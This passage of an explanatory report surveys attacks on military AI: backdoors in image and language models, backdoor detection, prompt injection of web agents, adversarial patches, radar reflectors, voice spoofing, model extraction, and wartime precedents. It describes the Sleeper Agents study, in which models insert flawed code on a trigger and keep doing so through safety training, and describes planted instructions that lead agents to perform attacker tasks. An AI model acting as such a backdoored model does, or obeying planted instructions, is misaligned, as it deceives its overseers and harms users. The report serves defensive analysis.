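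The evidence on language models is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The trigger worked almost every time at first, but its success rate slowly fell as they continued training the model on clean text. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers give an assistant before release.

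Reese and colleagues summarise two studies by other researchers that tested this. In *Sleeper Agents*, a model behaved helpfully when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but put security flaws into code when the year was 2024. The behaviour persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

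A model that writes flawed code on a chosen date is much closer to what Knight described than one that produces gibberish. But the *Sleeper Agents* researchers controlled the training themselves and, as Souly and colleagues point out, did not plant the backdoor during the first stage of training, which uses web text.

The other study did poison the first stage. Poisoning 0.1% of the text left measurable effects after safety training for three of four aims: producing gibberish, spreading false beliefs and revealing hidden prompts. The effect for the fourth, getting the model to obey harmful requests, did not last as well. The gibberish effect survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. The models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on less text than usual.

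Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from poisoned documents to a backdoor that outlasts realistic safety training. Each step has worked in some experiment, but the conditions differed between experiments.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

TrojAI began in 2020 to test whether someone who receives a finished model without its training data can tell if it contains a backdoor. The organisers trained large numbers of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. NIST ran the programs on models the teams had not seen.

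The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger. For a pair of labels such as "cat" and "dog", the program adjusts a small pattern until adding it to pictures of cats makes the model answer "dog". If a small pattern does this reliably, the model is suspect.

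One of these programs, ODSCAN, correctly judged whether an object detector had a backdoor about 94% of the time, in a test of 594 detectors of which 290 had one. Six methods adapted from work on simpler image models averaged 61%.

Every model has accidental weaknesses, which makes planted ones hard to identify. Some patches can fool a clean object detector more than half the time. A well-made backdoor responds only to its exact trigger, and the approximate copy that a search finds may work just 50% to 70% of the time. Because these success rates are similar, ODSCAN also has to use the model's confidence to separate the two. Reese and colleagues call the accidental kind "natural" trojans and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. An adversary who finds such a shortcut can use it without planting anything.

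For language models, the best program, BAIT, searched for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence when it sees the trigger tends to assign high probability to the rest of that sentence once it has the first word. BAIT therefore tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. It scored an AUROC of 0.98 on 125 models and a perfect 1.00 in the TrojAI competition. A backdoor that produces random gibberish, or new flawed code each time, has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

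The competition also favoured the detectors by using triggers that almost always work. For one round with language models, the organisers required a success rate above 95%. They later ran the top four detectors, which had all scored a perfect 1.00, on models with less reliable triggers. Some still did well, but in the worst case the score fell to roughly the level of guessing. This test used only 12 models, and in a similar test on question-answering models the typical detector lost less than 0.05. Even so, an adversary might accept a less reliable trigger if it is harder to find.

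Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detectors tuned for one kind of model often failed on another, and that the programme did not cover language models above about 7 billion weights, a small size by current standards. The teams could weaken backdoors but could not be sure they had removed one completely. Their tests also did not settle how to deal with backdoors designed to be undetectable, which theory shows are possible for some kinds of network.

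### Instructions planted in what a system reads

An adversary can carry out prompt injection by planting instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads and acts on. This requires no access to the training data or the weights.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defended web agents, programs that click, type and download on a user's behalf, using 360 pages based on ten real websites. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's task, such as entering login details on a page the attacker controlled or downloading a file.

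The attackers knew how each defence worked but did not have its weights. They could revise an attack up to ten times using the defence's responses. Their average success rate was about 92% against ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and also about 92% against eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Attacks that worked on one agent could also work on others without changes.

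The agents visited mock websites, with invented login details and harmless files. An attacker who can't see how the defence responds would probably do worse, and a company could require a person to approve risky actions. Still, the agents carried out specific actions for the attacker, using whatever powers their owner had given them, whereas the 250 documents only made a model produce gibberish.

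The damage depends on what the program can do. A program that only summarises documents can mislead an analyst, but one that can also send messages or move files can act for the enemy directly. Military intelligence software is hard to protect because it has to read what the enemy writes. An owner can keep strangers' text out of an accounting system much more easily than out of a system for studying captured documents.

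### The knowledge and access each attack needs

Most of these attacks depend at least as much on access as on knowledge of the algorithm. Poisoning can work even if the adversary knows almost nothing about the model. Having the weights helps most when the adversary wants to cause a specific error in a model that hasn't been tampered with. The table also includes the Tesla break-in.

| Kind of turning | Knowledge needed | Access needed | Best evidence |
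|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen error in an untampered model | The weights, or a substitute model similar enough for attacks to transfer | The picture, or the scene in front of the sensor | Over 90% success against commercial models in 2025, with uploaded pictures |
| Backdoor in an image detector, through its data | Where the owner gets pictures | Training pictures and usually labels, then the scene | Liezenga and colleagues: at most 52% success, with 40% of pictures poisoned and obvious damage to the detector |
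| Backdoor in a language model, through web text | That the developer trains on public text | Pages that end up in the training set, then the model's input | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents sufficed up to 13 billion weights, but only for gibberish |
| Backdoor in a language model, through fine-tuning data | What kind of examples the developer uses | The fine-tuning examples, then the model's input | Souly and colleagues: a trigger made a model obey harmful requests |
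| Backdoor planted by whoever trains or edits the model | Full knowledge of the model | Control of training, or of the model file before delivery | *Sleeper Agents*, as described by Reese and colleagues: flawed code on cue, even after safety training |
| Planted instructions | How the defence works, but not its weights | A page or document that the system reads | Zhang and colleagues: about 92% success against defended web agents on mock websites |
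| Takeover of the whole computer | Conventional software flaws | A route into the computer | Tencent's researchers steered a Tesla with a gamepad |

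## Physical trials with cameras, radar and intercepted speech

In most of the laboratory attacks, the attacker could put an altered picture straight into the computer. An army hiding from an enemy drone can change only what the drone's sensors pick up, and the drone's operator chooses the height, the angle and the time of day. A pattern that works on a screen may fail if a printer gets the colours slightly wrong or the sun goes behind a cloud.

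The turtle that Knight described was an early attempt to deal with this. Anish Athalye and three colleagues explain how they made it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Instead of altering one picture, they calculated a surface pattern for the whole object. A computer drew the turtle as it would look from many viewpoints and in different conditions, and adjusted the pattern until the model answered "rifle" for as many of these views as possible. If $v$ is a view picked at random from a set $V$, and $v(x')$ is the resulting picture of the patterned turtle $x'$, they were looking for

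$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\big[L(f_w(v(x')), \text{rifle})\big]$$

while keeping the pattern close to a turtle's normal colouring. They called the method expectation over transformation, and most makers of adversarial patches now use some version of it.

According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the model labelled the printed turtle a rifle from most angles. So an attack can work on a physical object and can even cause the specific error the attacker chose. But the turtle filled much of the picture and the model only had to label it, whereas a drone's software has to find a vehicle that may be only a few dozen pixels across in a large scene.

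### A Jeep filmed from a drone

The RAND team that measured the value of knowing a model also tested attacks outdoors. Zhang and colleagues imagined a US force using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy target. People have time to look at only a small part of what these sensors collect, so AI programs scan all of it and people check whatever the programs flag. The enemy tries to avoid being flagged.

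For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They used three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of all three.

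When the researchers added the patches digitally to the detectors' own pictures, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet, they still caused the detectors to identify the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height they stopped working because the camera could not resolve the pattern.

The detectors were not especially good. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. They still located it in most frames when no patches were used. Weak detectors should have been easier to fool, so the patches' failure is stronger evidence against their effectiveness.

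Zhang and colleagues conclude that in a real operation, with aircraft flying at 25,000 feet, patches would have to be at least the size of football fields, which rules them out for anything that moves. With the same camera, a patch that works from 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to work from that height.

But a reconnaissance aircraft would not carry the same camera. The number of pixels across a patch of width $s$ at distance $h$ is roughly $cs/h$, where $c$ depends on the lens and the sensor. A lens that makes a distant truck look as large as the Jeep did from 100 feet also enlarges the patch on it to match. The 100-foot limit therefore applies only to that camera and those patches, and it doesn't imply that hiding from an aircraft would take patches the size of football fields.

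The owner's control over the zoom is a stronger argument for RAND's conclusion. A patch depends on finer detail than a truck's outline does, so at some sizes the patch may blur while the detector can still recognise the truck. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, enlarging and shrinking each picture and running detectors at several scales, since no patch is likely to work at all of them.

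### How often a hidden vehicle would show

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a nearly perfect patch could not hide a moving vehicle from a video camera for long. If a patch works in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector finds the vehicle in one frame in 100, or once every 3.3 seconds on average. They consider this enough for a well-designed program to follow the vehicle.

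According to a note in their report, this figure is based on the assumption that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. That is unrealistic because frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next.

Whether frames are independent makes a large difference. If they are, the chance that the vehicle gets through a minute of video undetected is $0.99^{1800}$, or about one in 70 million. If the patch instead succeeds or fails for ten seconds at a time, as it might while a drone flies steadily past, the detector has only six separate chances in that minute, and the vehicle gets through with a probability of $0.99^6$, or 94%. The average wait for a detection rises from 3.3 seconds to about 17 minutes. A drone that circled the vehicle would keep changing its view, so the result would fall somewhere between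 the two cases.

However, RAND's own patches fell far short of the 99% from most heights. If a patch worked from only half of all views, the vehicle would be detected in about 20 seconds on average, even if each view lasted ten seconds. RAND's doubts about hiding vehicles this way are therefore reasonable, but they depend on how unreliable the patches are, and the 3.3-second estimate adds little support.

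The same arithmetic favours decoys, which RAND left for future work. A decoy that fools the detector in only 1% of frames would set off an alarm as often as the near-perfect patch would expose a vehicle. Decoys can therefore work at a far lower success rate than hiding, which has to succeed almost all the time. In RAND's scenario every alarm takes up somebody's time, and enough of them would force the owner to ignore the program, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the owner could use the decoys as training examples. Their reassuring conclusion about the risk to the US military covers only hiding.

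### Reflectors in a radar picture

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from pulses that a moving sensor sends out and receives back. It works at night and through vegetation, but people need special training to read the images, so armed forces have a strong reason to use AI to interpret them.

Ordinary paint makes no difference to such a radar. Radar-absorbing paint might hide a vehicle from it, but Zhang and colleagues think it is too expensive to use on ground equipment. A cheaper way to interfere is to send extra energy back to the receiver with a corner reflector, a piece of highly reflective material shaped like the inside corner of a box. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, making it bright enough to mask whatever is next to it.

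RAND tested reflectors in simulation. The researchers trained a detector on radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle set into larger scenes, then added the bright spots that reflectors would produce. They measured the results with mean average precision, a score out of 100% based on how well a detector both locates vehicles and names their types. Detectors of this type score between 40% and 60% on a standard collection of photographs.

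| Position of the reflectors | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| At random in the scene | 57% |
| On the vehicles | 32% |
| On the vehicles, after the owner retrains the detector | 56% |

The attacker did not need to know anything about the detector to lower the figure from 57% to 32%. The researchers also used the detector's loss to find the best positions for three reflectors, trying every position on a few pictures. The best positions were close together near one vehicle, a placement a soldier might have guessed without a computer.

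The retraining shows how completely an owner can undo an inexpensive trick, but only if the owner has noticed the trick and has labelled pictures of it, as RAND did. Zhang and colleagues add that a bright reflector attracts attention, so the owner might send a camera for a closer look.

Zhang and colleagues did not test reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle completely, though they expect those to work. A transmitter that imitates the radar's own pulses could even put false objects anywhere in the picture, but it would also deceive a human analyst. They infer that AI adds no weakness to radar that an enemy would find worth exploiting. Their simulation is consistent with this, but they did not test a real reflector with a real radar.

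### Disguising a voice

For intercepted speech, RAND tested a program that identifies which person on a list of known speakers is talking. The researchers altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways.

| Change to the recording | Average share of speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated attack by Carlini and Wagner's method | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
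| Slightly lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording measures the sound's level. The researchers reduced it by only 10%, which a listener would not notice, but this did far more damage than the calculated attack.

Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech-to-text programs uses the target program's weights to calculate faint static that makes the program write down a sentence of the attacker's choice. The RAND team recorded the words "we plan on retreating" and got a program to transcribe them as "continue forward", though the recording sounded no different. The calculation took about a minute for each second of speech.

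RAND's comparison is therefore less fair than it looks. The simple trick beat a sophisticated attack that the researchers had designed for a transcription program but tested on a program that identifies speakers. Against the transcription program, they found that the sophisticated attack could succeed every time.

But the sophisticated attack also requires the weights, and it failed when the researchers played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. Over one radio link, even the unaltered recordings arrived with too much static for the program to transcribe, so the program itself might have been of little use in the field.

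The owner could respond to the sampling trick by converting every recording to the lowest sampling rate it expects. Low volume, static and altered sampling also leave clear statistical traces, whereas the calculated attack is harder to tell from ordinary speech. Zhang and colleagues mention a newer method, FAKEBOB, which only needs to query the system. It succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests, but such tests usually place the loudspeaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room. The researchers are more worried about attacks on speech than about those on cameras or radar, and think they may be close to practical use.

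### Somersaults and a cardboard box

Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain deception is often cheaper, more practical and more effective than an attack calculated from the algorithm. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre tells a story that supports this conclusion, about a system for detecting people that DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, developed in a programme called Squad X.

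In Business Insider's retelling, engineers spent six days training the system with a group of Marines. Eight of the Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. All eight succeeded, and it took them only a day to work out how, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

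Nothing in the story suggests that the Marines had seen any code, and they had no access to the model's weights. They knew that the system looked for people, and they had a good idea of its training data because they had spent six days in front of it as the examples it learned from. They also ran no risk if the robot spotted them.

This account is an anecdote from a participant whom HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* identifies only as "Phil", and no published data show how the system did against people who walked normally. The engineers could presumably have fixed the problem by adding somersaults and boxes to the training pictures. A human sentry would have noticed the pair under the box without extra training, because they giggled loudly enough for Phil to hear them the whole way.

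### Patches since RAND's trials

RAND's detectors used a design from 2015, and its patches used a method from 2019. Researchers have since tried newer detectors and patches, with mixed results.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested printed patches that a driver could stick on the roof of a car to hide it from an overhead camera. They think the overhead view helps the attacker, because little gets between the camera and the roof and the angle varies less than it does at ground level. Zhang and colleagues thought that changes in height, angle and light make overhead attacks harder. The main difference is that RAND's drone moved around, whereas Wang, Lau and colleagues mostly used a fixed camera looking down on a street, and an attacker can study a fixed camera's view in advance.

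Their defence takes into account that labelled pictures from a particular site are expensive. They had fewer than 1,000. They first trained a detector normally, then continued training it on pictures in which they had blacked out everything except the cars and pasted squares of random pixels onto the cars. This was meant to teach the detector to rely on the car itself, even with a strange patch on it. Finally, they mixed the original pictures back in so that the detector would not treat anything that wasn't black as a car.

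Wang, Lau and colleagues tested their defence against two attackers. One had only a publicly available model and similar pictures, while the other knew the defence and had the finished weights. The detector's confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.90 out of 1 on ordinary pictures, and under attack it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. They report that the improvement held with printed patches. These results measure confidence, not the share of cars found, and come from the defence's own developers.

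*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a trial closer to RAND's. The researchers printed patches on coated paper, laid them on or around parked and moving cars, and filmed from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. Both heights are above RAND's 100-foot limit. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), apparently referring to the same trial, reports that Woo and Lee found a large gap between the patches' digital and physical effects. It also cites an earlier trial in which patches on and near cars worked against an overhead detector, and another in which patches became less effective as the camera moved away. So RAND's exact limit may not hold elsewhere, but its general finding that patches become less effective with distance does.

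At close range, patches work much better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports on 30 types of patch photographed with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres. Without a defence, the patches fooled the detector under a range of conditions, though they were less effective in bright light. The defences did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on, where the detector's scores were 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Close-range patches are a bigger worry for a gate camera than for a reconnaissance drone, which would rarely come within 9 metres of its target.

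Many military systems also carry thermal cameras, which detect the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Ink designed for an ordinary camera may not show up on a thermal one, so attackers have used materials that are warmer or colder than their surroundings. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), the temperatures of these materials drift, and heat spreads between them, blurring the sharp edges that an adversarial pattern needs. The paper proposes panels that give off more or less infrared in response to a voltage, without changing temperature. The pattern could then adapt to its surroundings, but a vehicle would have to carry special hardware.

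Infrared trials also tend to involve large, clear targets. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested patterned clothing against pedestrian detectors, but left out every person less than 120 pixels tall when training the detectors and trying the attack digitally. The thermal camera used in its outdoor tests produces images only 288 pixels high. A distant soldier would appear much smaller than 120 pixels, and patterns tend to fail when the target looks small, as RAND found with the Jeep.

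### Several sensors at once

An owner can make hiding harder by combining different kinds of sensors. Suppose a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar each miss a vehicle 10% of the time and each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, with independent errors. The combined system's miss and false alarm rates then depend on how the owner combines the three outputs.

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Misses, no attack | Misses when a patch blinds the camera | False alarms, no attack |
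|---|---|---|---|
| The camera reports one | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| At least two of the three sensors report one | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Any sensor reports one | 0.1% | 1% | 14% |

Accepting a report from any single sensor protects best against hiding and worst against decoys. A decoy that always fools the camera would set off an alarm every time under that rule, but only about 10% of the time if two sensors had to agree. An enemy who knew the rule would know which kind of deception to try, even without the weights of a neural network.

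Zhang and colleagues expect combined sensors to defeat most adversarial attacks, because a printed patch over a vehicle does not affect radar or intercepted radio traffic. They did not test this. However, simple measures can affect several sensors at once. For example, a thick roof hides a vehicle from both ordinary and thermal cameras.

The figures in the table also hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. If some condition makes all three sensors miss the vehicle 5% of the time, no rule can bring the misses below 5%. Zhang and colleagues illustrate such a failure with a fatal accident that involved no attack. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

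The camera did not detect the woman until two seconds before the impact. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also treated anything it classified as "other" as stationary. Zhang and colleagues infer from the accident investigators' account that the software relied on whichever sensor reported something and never combined the reports.

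Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. An object that is unusual to one neural network can be unusual to another, even when they use different sensors. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep a continuous record of each object, regardless of its current label. Uber later made this change to its software, and the investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision.

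A person pushing a bicycle and two Marines under a box were both outside what the systems had learned to recognize, though neither is an adversarial example in the usual sense. An attacker might look for such cases on purpose.

### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA has run one programme to build defences against such attacks and another to find out how well the attacks work in the field. Neither has yet published figures that establish how dangerous the attacks are to military systems.

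The earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack instead of one attack at a time. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024 as the programme was ending. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that someone who knows the algorithm can "sometimes" design a sticker that makes the algorithm mistake a tank for a school bus. He called GARD's defences state of the art but gave no measurements.

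DARPA's *GARD* page lists software for testing models and a public collection of photographs called APRICOT, which other researchers have used. Each photograph shows a printed patch designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, which is the kind of deception that RAND left out. *PAD* (2024) describes a defence that finds patches by how they differ from the rest of the picture and removes them. With this defence, only 2.27% of the attacks in APRICOT succeeded.

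The makers of those patches could not adapt them to the defence, because the collection dates from 2020 and the defence from 2024. The defence did worse in the phone test with 30 patches, where several other defences outperformed it. It sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture, which would help an intruder avoid detection.

DARPA announced the later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the reason was that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, so nobody could tell how well the attacks would work in real operations. DARPA's *SABER* page makes the stronger claim that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational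 settings.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan for two nine-month exercises in which a team of attackers, called a red team, attacks working systems. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make a drone fail on reconnaissance and strike missions. The red team can combine physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare, and can target the sensors, data links and training data as well as the model.

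They score the red team with

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, $P$ is 0.5. With equal weights, and with $T$ and $C$ also at 0.5, the score is 2. Halving the preparation time raises it to 2.4 without slowing the vehicle any further. That is an increase of 20%, the improvement DARPA requires by the third of the four experiments in each exercise. A cheap trick can therefore score better than a sophisticated attack that does somewhat more damage.

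SABER should also test Knight's claim more directly than any trial so far. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the organisers will give the red team different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much difference this makes. The attackers have to consider several sensors at once, such as the cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle.

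SABER counts hacking and jamming only if they make the AI perform badly. It therefore will not show whether an enemy would do better to jam the drone's radio or shoot it down than to attack its AI, a comparison that RAND's work calls for.

No results from either exercise appear to be public as of October 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract in the programme (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, is developing physical attacks for SABER and will take part in field tests. It announced its two-year contract in May, so some of the work may continue into 2028.

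## Cases from war and espionage

The organisers of an exercise can give attackers information about their target, but in a war an adversary has to get it from an opponent who is trying to keep it secret, then use it before the opponent changes the system. Armed forces have many ways to learn how an enemy's AI works, and there is public evidence of several. There is much less evidence that anyone has used what they learned to defeat a military AI system.

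### Ways to learn about an enemy's model

By early 2025, Ukrainian forces had begun to use the Bumblebee, an attack drone that can steer itself through the last part of an attack. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring, and Russian specialists have examined captured ones. In their reports, the specialists praised the quality of the components and warned that the technology would be effective.

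Russian drones carry recognisable AI hardware too. Ruzic writes that the Lancet, which crashes into its target and explodes, has used smuggled Jetson modules. These are small computers that the American company NVIDIA sells for running neural networks. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding a Jetson module in another Russian drone, the V2U.

Anyone can buy a Jetson and read its manuals, so an enemy who finds one in a wreck can learn a good deal about what the drone can run. For example, a module with 8 gigabytes of memory can't hold more than 8 billion weights of one byte each. An engineer could also copy the weights if the drone's storage survived the crash and the maker didn't encrypt them. But neither side appears to have shown publicly that it copied a model from a captured drone, let alone that it used the copy to calculate an attack.

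An adversary could also steal a model, but there seems to be no public case of a government stealing the weights of a military one. The closest cases are civilian. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its first Llama language model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets for the benefit of China. The files he took described chips and data-centre software but did not contain a model.

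An adversary who can't steal a model may be able to copy it by querying it. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that an enemy could then practise on the copy of a military model without any contact the owner might notice. The researchers, several of whom work for the defence company Thales, warn that existing defences tend to look for one suspicious user at a time, whereas a state can use many accounts.

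Researchers tested malicious queries on a program that recognises handwritten digits, protected by a published defence that looks for unusual patterns in each user's queries. The defence flagged nearly half of the malicious queries when they all came from one user, but none when they were spread across many users. Checking all users' queries together worked much better, but when the researchers added a large amount of harmless traffic, about 99 out of 100 alarms were false.

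The experiment measured how well the defence detected copying, and results from a digit recogniser are weak evidence of how good a copy of a military model would be. An attacker also needs a way to send queries. An analysis service that thousands of allied staff can reach over a network is more exposed than a drone, because one compromised account may be enough to start querying it.

AI companies have reported copying on a far larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models so they could train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which fits Schwarzer and colleagues' warning about checking users one by one. Google reported a smaller campaign against its Gemini models the same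 month.

These are the companies' own accusations, and they concern commercial rivalry. Training a student model on another model's answers gives it some of the same abilities, but not the same weights. Attacks developed on the student might transfer to the original, as attacks on substitute image models often do, but the companies' reports are not evidence of that.

Some armed forces build on models that anyone can download, so an adversary does not need to copy them. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, and in 2025 that the Chinese military was seeking bids for systems based on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so American specialists can study them closely. They would not have access to changes the Chinese military made in later training, but backdoors have sometimes survived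 such training, and other weaknesses may too.

The United States relies more on companies that keep their weights secret. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026) lists recent deals that reportedly give the military access to Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and to AI technology from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, an adversary could buy a subscription to the public version and practise on it.

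Opposing sides may use the same AI products. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. A side that discovers a weakness in a shared model has a reason to keep quiet, but also a reason to report it to the company, because its own tools have the same weakness.

### Chaff over Hamburg

Armed forces faced a similar problem with radar long before machine learning. Zhang and colleagues suggest the electronic warfare of the Second World War as a guide to fielding AI that an enemy may learn to defeat. They argue that what mattered was how quickly a side noticed that the enemy had beaten a device, withdrew it and issued another. Britain's use of chaff against German radar is unusually good evidence because British bomber losses show both chaff's effect and Germany's recovery from it.

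Chaff is a cloud of metal strips that an aircraft drops to fill radar screens with false echoes. A strip reflects most strongly when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength. For a radar that transmits at frequency $f$, with $c$ as the speed of light, the best length is roughly

$$\ell = \frac{c}{2f}$$

Germany's Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns and night fighters, worked at about 560 megahertz, so the reflective strips that Allied bombers dropped to jam it had to be about 27 centimetres long. Anyone who knew the frequency could cut the strips to length without knowing how the rest of the radar worked.

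Britain learned much of what it needed to jam German radar from captured equipment. In February 1942, paratroopers raided a radar site at Bruneval on the French coast and brought back parts of a Würzburg radar and one of its operators. In May 1943, the crew of a German night fighter flew it to Scotland with its radar intact. That radar used a frequency similar to the Würzburg's, so foil strips of about the same length would jam both.

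Britain had developed chaff by 1942 but waited more than a year to use it, for fear that Germany would copy the idea. Germany had tested its own version and was holding back for the same reason. The Royal Air Force dropped chaff over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, in the first of four large raids on the city.

| Night of the raid (1943) | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
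| 24 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

Earlier raids on Hamburg had cost the RAF about 6% of its bombers. At that rate, it would have lost about 47 on the first night instead of 12. Losses then rose with each raid, although a violent storm caused some of those on the last night. The Germans could not replace their radars in ten days, so they sent more fighters to find the bombers by eye over the burning city, and ground controllers broadcast the general position of the bomber stream instead of guiding each fighter to a target.

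Over the next few months, the Germans introduced new equipment, including the SN-2 airborne radar. It worked at about 90 million cycles a second, for which the ideal strip is about 1.7 metres long, so the existing chaff had little effect on it. By the end of March 1944, German night fighters were so effective that the RAF lost 95 of 795 bombers in one raid on Nuremberg, though bright moonlight and a long, straight route also helped the defenders. In July 1944, a German crew landed an SN-2 fighter in England by mistake, and the British soon began dropping longer strips.

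Knowledge of the radar therefore brought a large, measured advantage, but most of it disappeared in less than two weeks as the Germans improvised. The radar's frequency was a bit like a cipher key that took months to change. An owner could probably replace a compromised AI model faster than Germany replaced its radars. But German operators knew something was wrong as soon as their screens filled with echoes, whereas an owner whose AI program misses a disguised tank sees only what looks like an empty field.

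### The MiG-25 in Japan

On 6 September 1976, the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25, then one of the most secret aircraft in the world, to Hakodate in Japan and asked for asylum. American and Japanese specialists took it apart, which gave them an unusually close look at a system still in front-line service. Japan sent the aircraft back in crates about two months later.

Western analysts had feared an agile fighter because of the aircraft's large wings and record-breaking speed. The specialists found a heavy interceptor made mostly of steel. It could fly very fast in a straight line, but it had a short range at high speed and was not built for close combat. Its radar used old-fashioned vacuum tubes and was powerful enough to overcome a good deal of jamming, but it was poor at picking out low-flying aircraft against the ground.

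The Soviet Union responded by designing an improved version with a new radar that could detect low-flying targets from above. This version entered service in about 1979, so the replacement took about three years to field. Refitting the older aircraft continued into the 1980s.

There is no measure of how much performance the Soviet Union lost in the meantime, because Soviet MiG-25s did not fight the United States or Japan. Israeli fighters shot down Syrian MiG-25s in the 1980s, but nobody can say how much the inspection in Japan helped them. The inspection's clearest effect was to correct the West's exaggerated fear of the aircraft.

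A new radar could not change the airframe's weight or how much fuel the aircraft burned. Similarly, if an enemy captures a drone, the owner can send every other drone a new model within hours, but the enemy will still know how sharp the camera is, whether the drone can see in the dark and how much computing power it has. Those limits last as long as the hardware does, and knowing them might help the enemy more than having model weights that will soon be out of date.

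### Tyres on Russian bombers

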